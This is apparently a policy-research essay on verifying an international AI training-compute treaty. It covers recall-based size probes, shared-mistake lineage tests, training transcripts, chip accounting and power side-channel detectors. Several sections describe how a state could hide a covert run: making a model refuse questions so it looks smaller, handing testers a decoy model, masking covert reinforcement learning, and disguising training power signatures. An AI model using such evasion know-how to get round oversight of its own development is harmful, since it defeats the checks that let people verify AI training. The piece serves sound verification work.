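Outsiders could answer the first question because DeepSeek's technical report contained the figures needed to calculate training compute in two ways, from parameters and tokens or from chips and hours. They could do both calculations and check whether the results agreed. The report had been public for about a month when Wang made his claim.

DeepSeek had also published V3's parameters. Epoch AI used the settings file to calculate that the experts selected by the router contain about 653 billion parameters, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. Outsiders could also run the models on their own computers. The security company CrowdStrike did this with R1 and found it comparable to Western models at programming, according to the House committee's letter.

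The number of training tokens is harder to check, because training on more text does not make the model file larger. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 44 trillion tokens and reported 14.8 trillion, the actual compute would have been about 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek could also have understated the chip-hours to match. Epoch AI found the stated number of tokens reasonable for a model of this size and saw no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting its costs. The check shows that V3 did not require a hidden cluster, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek had one.

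### How a treaty case would differ

The US export rules restrict which chips a Chinese company can obtain, but not how much computation it does with them. Smuggling a single H100 breaks those rules even if nobody uses it for training. DeepSeek could therefore publish a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP without admitting to any violation. That run would have been more than three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, so under the treaty, DeepSeek would have admitted to a violation by publishing the technical report that made its account believable.

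DeepSeek also had reasons to publish, since it wanted developers to use its models and benefited from a reputation for efficiency. A secret state programme would have no such reasons and could withhold the model and every figure about its training. If it did, foreign analysts could not repeat Epoch AI's calculation.

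## What tests of the model reveal about how it was trained

If a state withholds every figure about a model's training but lets the public use the model, outsiders can still test it by asking it questions. Its answers about obscure facts give a rough idea of how many parameters it has, and mistakes it shares with another model can show that one descends from the other. These tests can reveal a much larger model or an entirely new one, but they can't measure training compute and can barely detect extra reinforcement learning.

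### Why obscure facts take up parameters

A small model can learn to reason better because a single method can solve many equations. But reasoning can't determine the year a minor museum opened, so a model must either have stored the year during training or guess. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) calculates that storing such a year takes about 9 bits, even if the model already knows that it falls between 1500 and 2025. He cites studies that put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The amount of factual knowledge a model has therefore sets a lower limit on its number of parameters.

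A model with a billion parameters that stores 2 bits in each could hold over 200 million such years, more than any tester could ask about. Li therefore asks about a sample and compares the model's score with those of models whose size is public.

### Seven tiers of questions

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. For example, a model must name the capital of Norway in the first tier, the year of the Battle of Hastings in the third, the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded in the fifth, and the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) in the seventh. For about a quarter of the questions, it must give a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. A model that names only the right field, which it might have guessed, gets half a mark.

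He sorted the questions with six models of increasing size. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it, and questions that none of them could answer went into the seventh. A model's score is its average over the tiers. For 93 models with published parameters, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, the scores lie close to a line:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.8%, which corresponds to about 640 billion parameters, compared with its actual 671 billion.

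Most estimates are less accurate than that. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. Estimates were within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. His 90% interval extends a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so from the score alone, DeepSeek-V3 could have anywhere from 200 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

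An observer should expect larger errors than these on an unfamiliar model, because Li excluded models that refused very often or whose post-training had damaged their recall. In his full results, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, scored like a model with 1.5 trillion, and Hermes 3, which has 405 billion, scored like one with 22 billion.

Recall at a given model size has barely changed over time, which is the most useful result for a treaty. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. Better algorithms and data therefore raise reasoning scores without making a model look bigger on the recall test.

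### How far to trust the size estimates

The first version of Li's paper, posted in April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran his code and found two problems. The code raised negative tier scores to zero although Li's paper said it didn't, which inflated the scores of small models that guessed wildly. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, for instance because several researchers had the same name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

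Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without any review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He later removed the penalty for wrong answers that had caused the negative scores, and dropped 89 faulty questions. The figures in the previous section come from this revised version, which puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates above about 1 trillion are especially weak because hardly any published models are that large.

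The flat trend over time is better supported. Sturb and LawrenceC tested it in several ways, including by comparing only models from the same company, and it held each time. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) independently found that recall rises with the logarithm of model size, though with a looser fit (R² = 0.79 for 16 dense models). Meta's Llama models consistently recalled more than others of their size, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models recalled less. Training and data evidently matter too, so an observer learns more by comparing a rival's new model with its previous one than by estimating the new model's size from the general curve.

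### Memorised books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models remember texts that almost every developer's training data contains, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. A program shows the model between 4 and 24 tokens from a random point in one of 37 texts and asks for the next word. Larger models get more of these words right. The test also includes four obscure texts for comparison. It takes 123,000 queries per model, because it uses six excerpt lengths, 100 positions and five wordings of the request.

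Nikolić condenses the results into a single index, z, chosen to capture as much as possible of the difference between models, and fits a curve to 19 dense models:

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

N is again in billions. The fit is close (R² = 0.95), and when Nikolić left each model out of the fit in turn, the estimate for that model was always within a factor of 2. A second method compares two models text by text to determine which is larger. About 90% of its positive verdicts on the dense models were correct. This method suits an observer who mainly wants to know whether a rival's new model is bigger than its old one.

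The index works less well for mixture-of-experts models, for which Nikolić gives only a lower bound on size. The bound was valid for all 16 models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so it can't be scaled up to an estimate.

Tests based on books and tests based on obscure facts can also give conflicting results. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7 points lower than Claude 3.5 Haiku on Li's factual questions, which would suggest a smaller model, but Nikolić's book-based lower bound rose from 35 billion to 49 billion parameters. Nikolić attributes the lower factual score to refusals. An observer who ran only one of the tests might have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about whether the model had grown.

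### Price and speed

Analysts more often estimate size from what a model costs and how fast it generates text. The chips have to read the active parameters from memory to generate each token. An H100 can read about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second. If each parameter takes one byte, a single chip can read 37 billion parameters about 90 times a second, which limits it to about 90 tokens a second for one user.

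An outsider who sees 90 tokens a second doesn't know how many chips produced them. Eight chips working together at full efficiency could reach that speed with a model of almost 300 billion active parameters. The size inferred from speed also depends on how many bytes each parameter takes and how many users share the chips. Li says such estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2 or more, though his own test is even less certain. Prices also reflect the provider's profit margin or subsidy. A government trying to conceal a model's size could set any price and slow the answers down.

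The two approaches are still worth combining because they measure different things. Speed depends mainly on active parameters. Li found that total parameters predicted the recall scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), presumably because all the experts store facts. Sturb and LawrenceC think this comparison exaggerates the difference, since the models have similar numbers of active parameters, but they accept that total parameters are the better predictor.

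### From size to training compute

In C ≈ 6ND, N counts only active parameters. An observer who took the 640 billion parameters estimated from DeepSeek-V3's recall score and treated the model as dense would calculate 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP for its 14.8 trillion training tokens, which is 17 times too high. Even if the observer knew the number of tokens and the share of active parameters, the uncertainty in size alone would leave a range of about 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

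Nobody outside the laboratory knows D, the number of training tokens, and a model's recall of facts is a poor guide to it. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The model might recall somewhat more than others of its size, but its capacity for facts would fill up, and its score would still suggest a small model trained within the limit.

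Better factual recall doesn't prove that a developer broke the limit on training compute. A developer can add experts to a mixture-of-experts model so that it stores more facts with about the same training compute per token.

### Shared mistakes and ancestry

A model that doesn't know when a bridge opened can name any of dozens of plausible years, and separately trained models seldom choose the same one. A model that a developer has trained further from an older one tends to repeat the older model's guesses. Li measures this on the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers:

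shared-mistake rate = questions with the same wrong answer from both models / questions that both models answer wrongly

Refusals don't count as wrong answers. Rates of 0.30 or more are typical of models with the same underlying parameters. Rates between 0.10 and 0.30 suggest further training from a common ancestor, or distillation. Models with rates below 0.10 look unrelated, even if they share a brand name. The median rate for models from different companies is zero.

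| Older and newer model | Shared-mistake rate | Likely relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 0.89 | Further training, as Anthropic itself describes it |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 0.23 | Further training |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 0.33 | Further training |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.09 | Full retraining |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 0.02 | Full retraining |

If the rate shows that a rival retrained its model from scratch, the rival must have done a new pre-training run somewhere, and the other parties can ask where. If it shows further training, the rival may have done only a short run or may have continued pre-training for months. Li has no scale for converting the rate into FLOP, so the other parties can't tell which from the rate alone.

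The verdicts often depend on a few answers. The rate for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 comes from nine questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 got the same 33 questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer to three of them. One more matching wrong answer would have raised their rate above 0.10 and changed the verdict to further training. Li calls such results suggestive, and outsiders can't check them for closed models.

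### Traces of a teacher

A model trained on another company's model might also pick up that model's mistakes. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, and a small number scored at least 0.20. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 against GPT-4o, a Llama model, a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Li thinks Baidu trained it heavily on the outputs of several models.

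The evidence against any particular company is weaker. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer on about 8 of 21 questions, but among 14,000 pairs of models, a few should match that well by chance. The rate also doesn't show which model learned from which, or whether both learned from a third. Llama 3.1 70B shares mistakes with many models, most likely because many developers used it to generate training data. Sturb and LawrenceC add that the marking scheme favours the way Claude models phrase their answers, which could distort comparisons between companies. Comparisons within one company should be less affected.

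A low rate of shared errors doesn't rule out copying. Stanford's small reasoning model, s1, improved after training on a thousand worked problems, but those problems probably didn't pass on factual errors such as a wrong opening date for a bridge. If a state trained a large teacher in secret, outsiders couldn't compare its answers with the student's.

### What each explanation should look like

The table below combines these tests with the comparisons in earlier sections. Its entries are expected results, and a developer could disguise several of them. The column for a fixed token budget assumes testers also keep the scaffold and questions the same.

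| Explanation | Factual recall | Score at a fixed token budget | Breadth of gain | Price and speed per token | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient training algorithm | Depends on total size | Rises | Broad | Depends on active size | New model |
| Better data | Little change | Rises | Mostly the targeted skills | No change | New or further-trained model |
| Distillation | Little change | Rises | Skills in the copied text | No change | New or further-trained model, perhaps with the teacher's mistakes |
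| Legal reinforcement learning | Little change | Rises | Mostly tasks a program can check | No change | Further-trained model |
| More compute per answer | Little change | No change | Mostly reasoning tasks | No change, but answers cost more | Same model |
| Scaffold or better elicitation | No change without tools | No change | Tasks that suit the scaffold | No change | Same model |
| Change in the test | No change | No change | One test | No change | Same model |
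| Covert pre-training of a larger model | Rises | Rises | Broad | Slower and dearer | New model |
| Covert pre-training of a small model for longer | Little change | Rises | Broad | No change | New or further-trained model |
| Covert reinforcement learning | Little change | Rises | Mostly tasks a program can check | No change | Further-trained model |

The tests are best at recognising gains that involved no training. Among the covert runs, only pre-training a larger model clearly changes recall and speed, but a compliant developer with a better algorithm could also have built a larger model. The rows for covert and legal reinforcement learning are identical, so the tests cannot distinguish them.

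### A leap in mathematics

An observer might, for example, apply the table to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which scored 64 points higher on AIME 2024 than the pre-trained model it was built from. A gain that large would alarm any treaty party.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the same size, but V3 scored 68.8% on Li's questions and R1 scored 70.3%. That gap corresponds to 24% more parameters, a difference far too small to be meaningful on this test. Letting a model reason before it answers raised recall by an average of 2.3 points across 30 comparisons, which alone could explain the gap.

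Suppose the observer also finds 40 obscure questions that both models answer wrongly, and the models give the same wrong answer on 18 of them. The shared-mistake rate is 0.45, so R1 almost certainly descends from V3. Together with the recall scores, this makes a new and larger pre-trained model a very poor explanation for R1's capability gain.

The observer next gives both models the same number of tokens per answer. If R1's lead disappears, longer answers explain it. If much of the lead remains and is widest in mathematics and programming, the likely causes are reinforcement learning, targeted data or copied solutions. All of these can fit within a compute limit.

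The tests would have ruled out a secret pre-training run for a larger model. But without DeepSeek's own figures on its reinforcement learning, an outsider could have learned almost nothing about the size of that phase.

### The blind spot for covert reinforcement learning

Two developers could start from the same published model. One applies 8 × 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning, just below the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23, while the other secretly applies 2 × 10^24, 20 times the ceiling. Both train on mathematics and programming problems, which contain few obscure facts, and neither adds parameters. Their models should therefore recall about as many facts as the original, cost the same per token and repeat many of its mistakes.

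The covert developer used 25 times as much compute for this phase. By Ord's estimate for OpenAI's early reasoning models, that might add about 21 points on AIME. A compliant developer could get a similar advantage from better practice problems or a better training recipe, so a higher score doesn't show that a developer broke the limit. A very long phase might change enough of the old model's guesses to lower the shared-mistake rate, but so could legal fine-tuning on new text.

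A developer who wanted to break the limit secretly would therefore have good reason to spend the extra compute on reinforcement learning. The other parties would need evidence about the computation itself, such as chip records.

### Refusals, lookups and deliberate concealment

Training a model to be cautious distorts the recall test, even when the developer is honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Most of the drop probably comes from refusals, since Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model. Taken at face value, the scores would imply that Anthropic had shrunk the model to less than a twentieth of its size.

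Deducting marks for wrong answers partly corrects for this, because it favours models that refuse over models that guess. Deducting two marks for each wrong answer raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which hardly ever refuses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. Nobody outside the companies knows which estimates are closer to the true sizes.

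Lookup tools cause the opposite error. If a provider quietly connects its model to a search engine, the model can answer obscure questions without having stored the facts, and a compliant developer may seem to have trained a much larger model than it did. Li doubts that providers use search for these questions, since no model answered more than about 28% of the hardest tier correctly.

Both methods of estimating size assume that the developer isn't trying to mislead the tester, as Nikolić states. A state hiding a large model could easily make it look small by training it to refuse questions about minor towns and bridges, or to forget famous books on the pretext of copyright. Refusals would also conceal the model's ancestry, since the test for shared mistakes works by comparing wrong answers.

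A developer can also keep facts out of a model from the start by anonymising its training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters trained this way correctly answered 3.8% of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, while an ordinary model with 135 million parameters answered 12.5%. On this test, the larger model would have looked like the smaller one, although it had more than 20 times as many parameters.

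Testers may not be using the model they think they are. Li cites a study in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own version. A state could similarly give foreign testers a small, legally trained model and keep a stronger one for its own laboratories and armed forces. If it never released the stronger model, outsiders could not test its answers.

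## What chip records and inspections can settle

A state accused of a covert training run could open its data centres and show inspectors how it trained the model. The inspectors would then learn the training compute, C, directly, whereas tests of the finished model only let them infer it from capability. Some of this could begin with existing technology, but the most convincing check needs a computing facility that both sides trust, and states haven't built one yet. Even a complete check would cover only the chips that inspectors know about, and it could force the accused state to reveal a valuable discovery.

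### From a chip count to a finished model

The rival described earlier has a new model that performs like one that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train with older methods. The rival says its own methods are six times as efficient, so it used only half the MIRI draft's ceiling. It also says the run took 17 days on its 1,000 H100s, some time in the past six months.

The rival would first declare its chips. Inspectors can count them, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none leave. From the count, they can calculate the most computing the fleet could have done. At 35% utilisation, 1,000 H100s can do about 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP in six months, more than five times the ceiling, so the count shows only that the rival could have broken the limit. If it had owned 50 chips, the count alone would have shown that those chips could not have broken the limit.

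Next, the rival would hand over its logs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a training transcript that contains everything needed to repeat a run, including the data, the settings, the seed for random choices, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The accused party writes the transcript, so it isn't proof by itself, but it gives inspectors specific claims to check instead of a general denial. The developer has to keep the transcript from the start, because it can't go back and save earlier checkpoints. It could also send inspectors a fingerprint of each checkpoint (a short code computed from the file) during training, so that it couldn't rewrite the transcript after an accusation.

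Inspectors would choose parts of a training run at random and repeat them on trusted hardware. They would load one checkpoint, train on the declared data with the declared settings, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. A match is evidence that the declared computation produces the second checkpoint from the first, and the inspectors can count the FLOP it takes.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the training run to check its transcript. If the transcript has 1,000 segments and 5% are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. Repeating those 60 segments takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or ten days on 100 H100s. But if only one segment is false, a sample of that size has a 6% chance of including it.

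A repeated segment may also differ slightly from the original, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a dishonest developer might exploit this tolerance to fake results it never computed, and lists tests for such fakes as an open research problem.

Finally, the inspectors have to connect the transcript to the model that raised suspicion. The transcript's last checkpoint should have the same parameters as that model, and should reach the same scores with the same scaffold and token budget. Its first checkpoint should contain random numbers, or the parameters of an older model whose compute the inspectors have already counted. If the training text came from another model, the inspectors also need to know which one.

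If all of this succeeds, the inspectors know both C and A, and they can explain the rival's gain without assuming a hidden cluster. The method also works for reinforcement learning, which tests of the finished model can barely measure. A full transcript would include the generated answers, so inspectors could count the compute used to generate them as well as the compute used for parameter updates.

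### Accounting for the other chip-hours

The verified run used only 9% of the fleet's capacity over the six months. The rival would have to account for most of the remaining capacity to show that the same chips were not also used for a larger run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator adds up the work that inspectors have verified and shows that too little capacity remains for a violation.

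In this example, the unexplained share of capacity must be below about 19%, because 19% of 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP is roughly the draft's ceiling. If the records covered three years instead of six months, the share would have to be below about 3%.

Even an honest developer's declared computation may not match what inspectors measure. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that needs 10^25 FLOP on paper may take 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips, so inspectors who measured the chips' activity would find a third of it unexplained. Baker and colleagues would look for other signs of undeclared work, such as declared jobs that run unusually slowly or chips that draw more power than those jobs require. They expect these measurements to be imprecise and think the approach suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared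 computing.

### Recognising training from power and network traffic

Inspectors could avoid reading much of the code if they could tell from outside what a chip was doing. During training, a chip regularly pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the model's parameters, which it doesn't do when the model is only answering questions.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. When they disguised training in four ways, an improved classifier caught at least 99% of three kinds and 48% to 88% of the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth kind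 to at least 98%.

A classifier that is 97% accurate could still cause problems in a large data centre. If it wrongly flagged 3% of inference traces, a site with 10,000 chips serving customers would have about 300 false alarms at any moment.

Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors briefly read the code on each chip to confirm that it was running approved work, record its power draw as a reference, and later investigate any departure from that pattern. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200 running a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, after a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. When the reference recording left out idle time, the monitor flagged almost all idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But a corrupted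 reference could make the monitor miss training without raising any false alarms, so inspectors have to control how the recording is made.

A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the roughly once-a-second power rhythm of a large training run. In simulations without deliberate disguise, they detected at least 96% of runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. Against the most effective disguise they tried, they still detected at least 87% of runs over a day. They haven't tested the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

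Network traffic can also help show whether chips are training a model or answering questions. During training, chips have to exchange updates to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. A group of chips answering questions at 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The pods could serve text to customers but could not efficiently train one model together.

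Slow connections between pods are more useful as evidence under a high compute ceiling than under a low one. At 35% utilisation, a single pod of 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than nine months. Newer methods of distributed training also let separate sites train one model while exchanging much less data. As those methods improve, slow connections become weaker evidence that no joint training took place, and inspectors have to monitor small sites too.

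Better algorithms cause a different problem. If the parties cut the ceiling to a third to offset a threefold efficiency gain, the share of computing that inspectors could leave unexplained would also fall to a third, from 19% to about 6% in the earlier example. A classifier accurate enough for the old ceiling might not be accurate enough for the new one. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in 2026, cites both trends as reasons why such indirect methods are hard to make robust against a determined cheat.

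A classifier also can't tell a legal training run from an illegal one. It may struggle with reinforcement learning, because some of the chips generate answers much as they would for customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable. Baker and colleagues think classification is useful but too coarse to complete any of their main verification tasks.

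An alarm should prompt an investigation, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends for chip smuggling. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then do a focused investigation, and only later demand more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown.

### What exists and what needs development

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop:

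| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips in a data centre | High | Under 1 year |
| Keep training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Limit data traffic between pods | High | Under 1 year |
| Compare power and network patterns with approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Account for all chip use | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-run parts of the training | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
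| Attach secure monitoring processors to chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

The estimate for power patterns looks reasonable so far, since Kimpson published a working test two years later, though only on a single chip. The monitoring processors in the last row, known as FlexHEGs, were still at an early design stage in 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They conclude this even when assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that distributed training works almost as well as training at one site.

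Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could expose a violation that the others missed. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power and similar signals. The sensors would be combined with re-running part of the computation. The other three layers rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

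The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a state trying to cheat. Chips already have some security features, but in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores ways to check a cluster's data traffic without a processor that both sides must trust, but it does not address whether the declared work is legal.

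Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so a covert run on that scale could involve many potential witnesses. But a state could use a smaller, carefully chosen team, and AI systems may take over some of the work.

All six layers are designed for computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft's ceiling is far below that scale.

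### Chips that inspectors don't know about

Inspectors could verify every operation on a state's declared chips and still know nothing about an undeclared cluster. If re-running the training shows that the declared chips could have produced the model in question, that model is no longer evidence of cheating, but the state may still have other chips or another model.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a violation. At a monitored site, inspectors can watch each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. New chips come from a very concentrated industry in which TSMC makes almost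 all advanced AI processors. Hidden chips must first be found, and smaller sites are harder to find.

Satellite images can usually reveal data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent (about 10 megawatts of power). Smaller ones are much harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings, though intelligence agencies may be able to find them. The figure comes from one public study by Koopmanschap and Barten, who accept that a state might succeed in hiding a larger site.

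Sales records help but leave a large gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had located the data centres for only 15% of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

How serious the gap is depends on the ceiling. The proposals compared set it between 10^24 FLOP, in the MIRI draft, and 10^27. At 35% utilisation, reaching 10^27 in a year takes about 90,000 H100s, a cluster that satellites would normally detect, while reaching 10^24 takes about 90. A low ceiling gives the parties more protection against better algorithms, but enforcing it means finding much smaller clusters.

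If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips made before the treaty. Those chips would matter less as they broke down, but better algorithms would meanwhile let the surviving ones train more capable models.

### Proof that gives away the secret

An innocent developer may still have good reasons to refuse inspection, even though secrecy would make its state look guilty. In the example, its defence is an algorithm that makes training six times as efficient. If inspectors learned how the algorithm worked and told their governments, every party could use it, and a legal run of 10^24 FLOP anywhere would match one that used to take 6 × 10^24. The accused state would prove its innocence but lose its advantage, and the treaty would allow more capable models than its drafters intended.

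Under MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), training runs large enough to require approval could use only techniques on an approved list. A developer with a secret algorithm would therefore have to disclose it before training, leave it out of the run or break the agreement.

Daley summarises a more general explanation of why arms control is so rare, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. In 1963, Washington wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Moscow offered three. Inspections would have helped because seismologists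 couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

Daley applies this argument to AI. A data centre may use the same chips to serve customers, train commercial models and do military work. Inspectors who check a training run there could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. He expects a cycle in which a state that fears spying withholds data, its rival becomes less certain about compliance and demands more access, and the first state grows more afraid. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also lets them extract more secrets from the same records.

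### Confidential checks in a shared facility

Harack and colleagues propose to resolve this dilemma with a data centre that both sides have verified and simple monitoring hardware at the inspected sites. The accused state would bring its transcript to the shared data centre, where an agreed program would re-run the samples and report only the result.

Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals could both trust the same building. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, so it knows that the program runs correctly. The accused side controls everything that leaves the building, including staff, storage devices and network connections. It can therefore make sure that only a few characters, such as "passed" or "failed", come out after a transcript of many terabytes goes in.

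Each side would still have to take a lot on trust. The inspectors may want to use the same type of chip as the accused state, and that state could have built a hidden flaw into it. The accused state would have to bring some of its most sensitive secrets into the inspection, and a single bribed guard could leak them. AISI has tried confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation, but the parties weren't rival governments. Daley cites an experiment that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

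Some information would leak even if the facility were perfectly secure. The other parties already know from their own tests that the rival's model performs like one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the facility reports that the run stayed below 10^24, they can work out that the rival's methods are more than three times as efficient as the old ones. They wouldn't know how the rival did it, but their own researchers would know that such a gain was possible.

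## Weighing a sudden gain as evidence of cheating

States will often have to judge a rival's model before any inspection, or after the rival has refused one. Their only evidence will then be the jump in capability and whatever they can learn by testing the model. The jump alone is weak evidence of a covert training run, but careless analysts can base a confident accusation on it.

### Twenty times in a year

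Suppose inspectors have verified that a rival's last model took 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24. A year later the rival releases a model whose effective compute seems to be 20 times as high. Effective compute (E) is software efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (C), so dividing 20 by the growth in A gives the growth in C. Anson Ho's best guess for software progress was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

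| Assumed software progress | Implied growth in training compute | Implied training run | Position under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Four times the limit |
| 10× | 2× | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | Legal |
| 50× | 0.4× | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Legal, and smaller than the last run |

Two analysts can start from the same data, do the division correctly, and still disagree about whether a run was legal. An analyst whose job is to catch every breach will assume 2×, calculate how large the run could plausibly have been, and report that it was four times over the limit. A colleague who uses the best guess will calculate how large the run probably was and report that it was legal.

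The conclusion changes at 8× software progress, because compute would then have grown 2.5-fold, to exactly 10^24 FLOP. If uncertainty about software progress follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 43% of the curve lies below 8×. This means about a 43% chance of cheating only if, before seeing the new model, an analyst thought a tenfold rise in the rival's training compute was as likely as a twofold one. A tenfold rise should seem much less likely if the rival has signed a treaty and admitted inspectors.

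### Odds before and after the jump

Bayes' rule is a way to combine new evidence with what an observer believed beforehand. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there was a covert run, divided by the probability of seeing it if there was none. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

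Suppose an observer starts with a 5% probability that the rival carried out a covert pre-training run, or odds of 1 to 19. If 60% of covert runs produce a jump like this one, and 30% of compliant developers make a similar jump in a given year, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds then rise to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%.

For example, if 5 of 100 developers cheat, 3 of them make a visible jump, and so do 28 or 29 of the 95 compliant developers. Only about one in ten of the developers suspected because of a jump has cheated, and the other two cheats attract no suspicion.

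A sudden gain is evidence of cheating only if it is more likely when a developer has trained covertly than when it has complied with the limit. Compliant developers can also make sudden gains by using better data, a new scaffold or more compute per answer. If they often do, such a gain is weak evidence of cheating, even if a covert run would produce exactly the same kind of jump.

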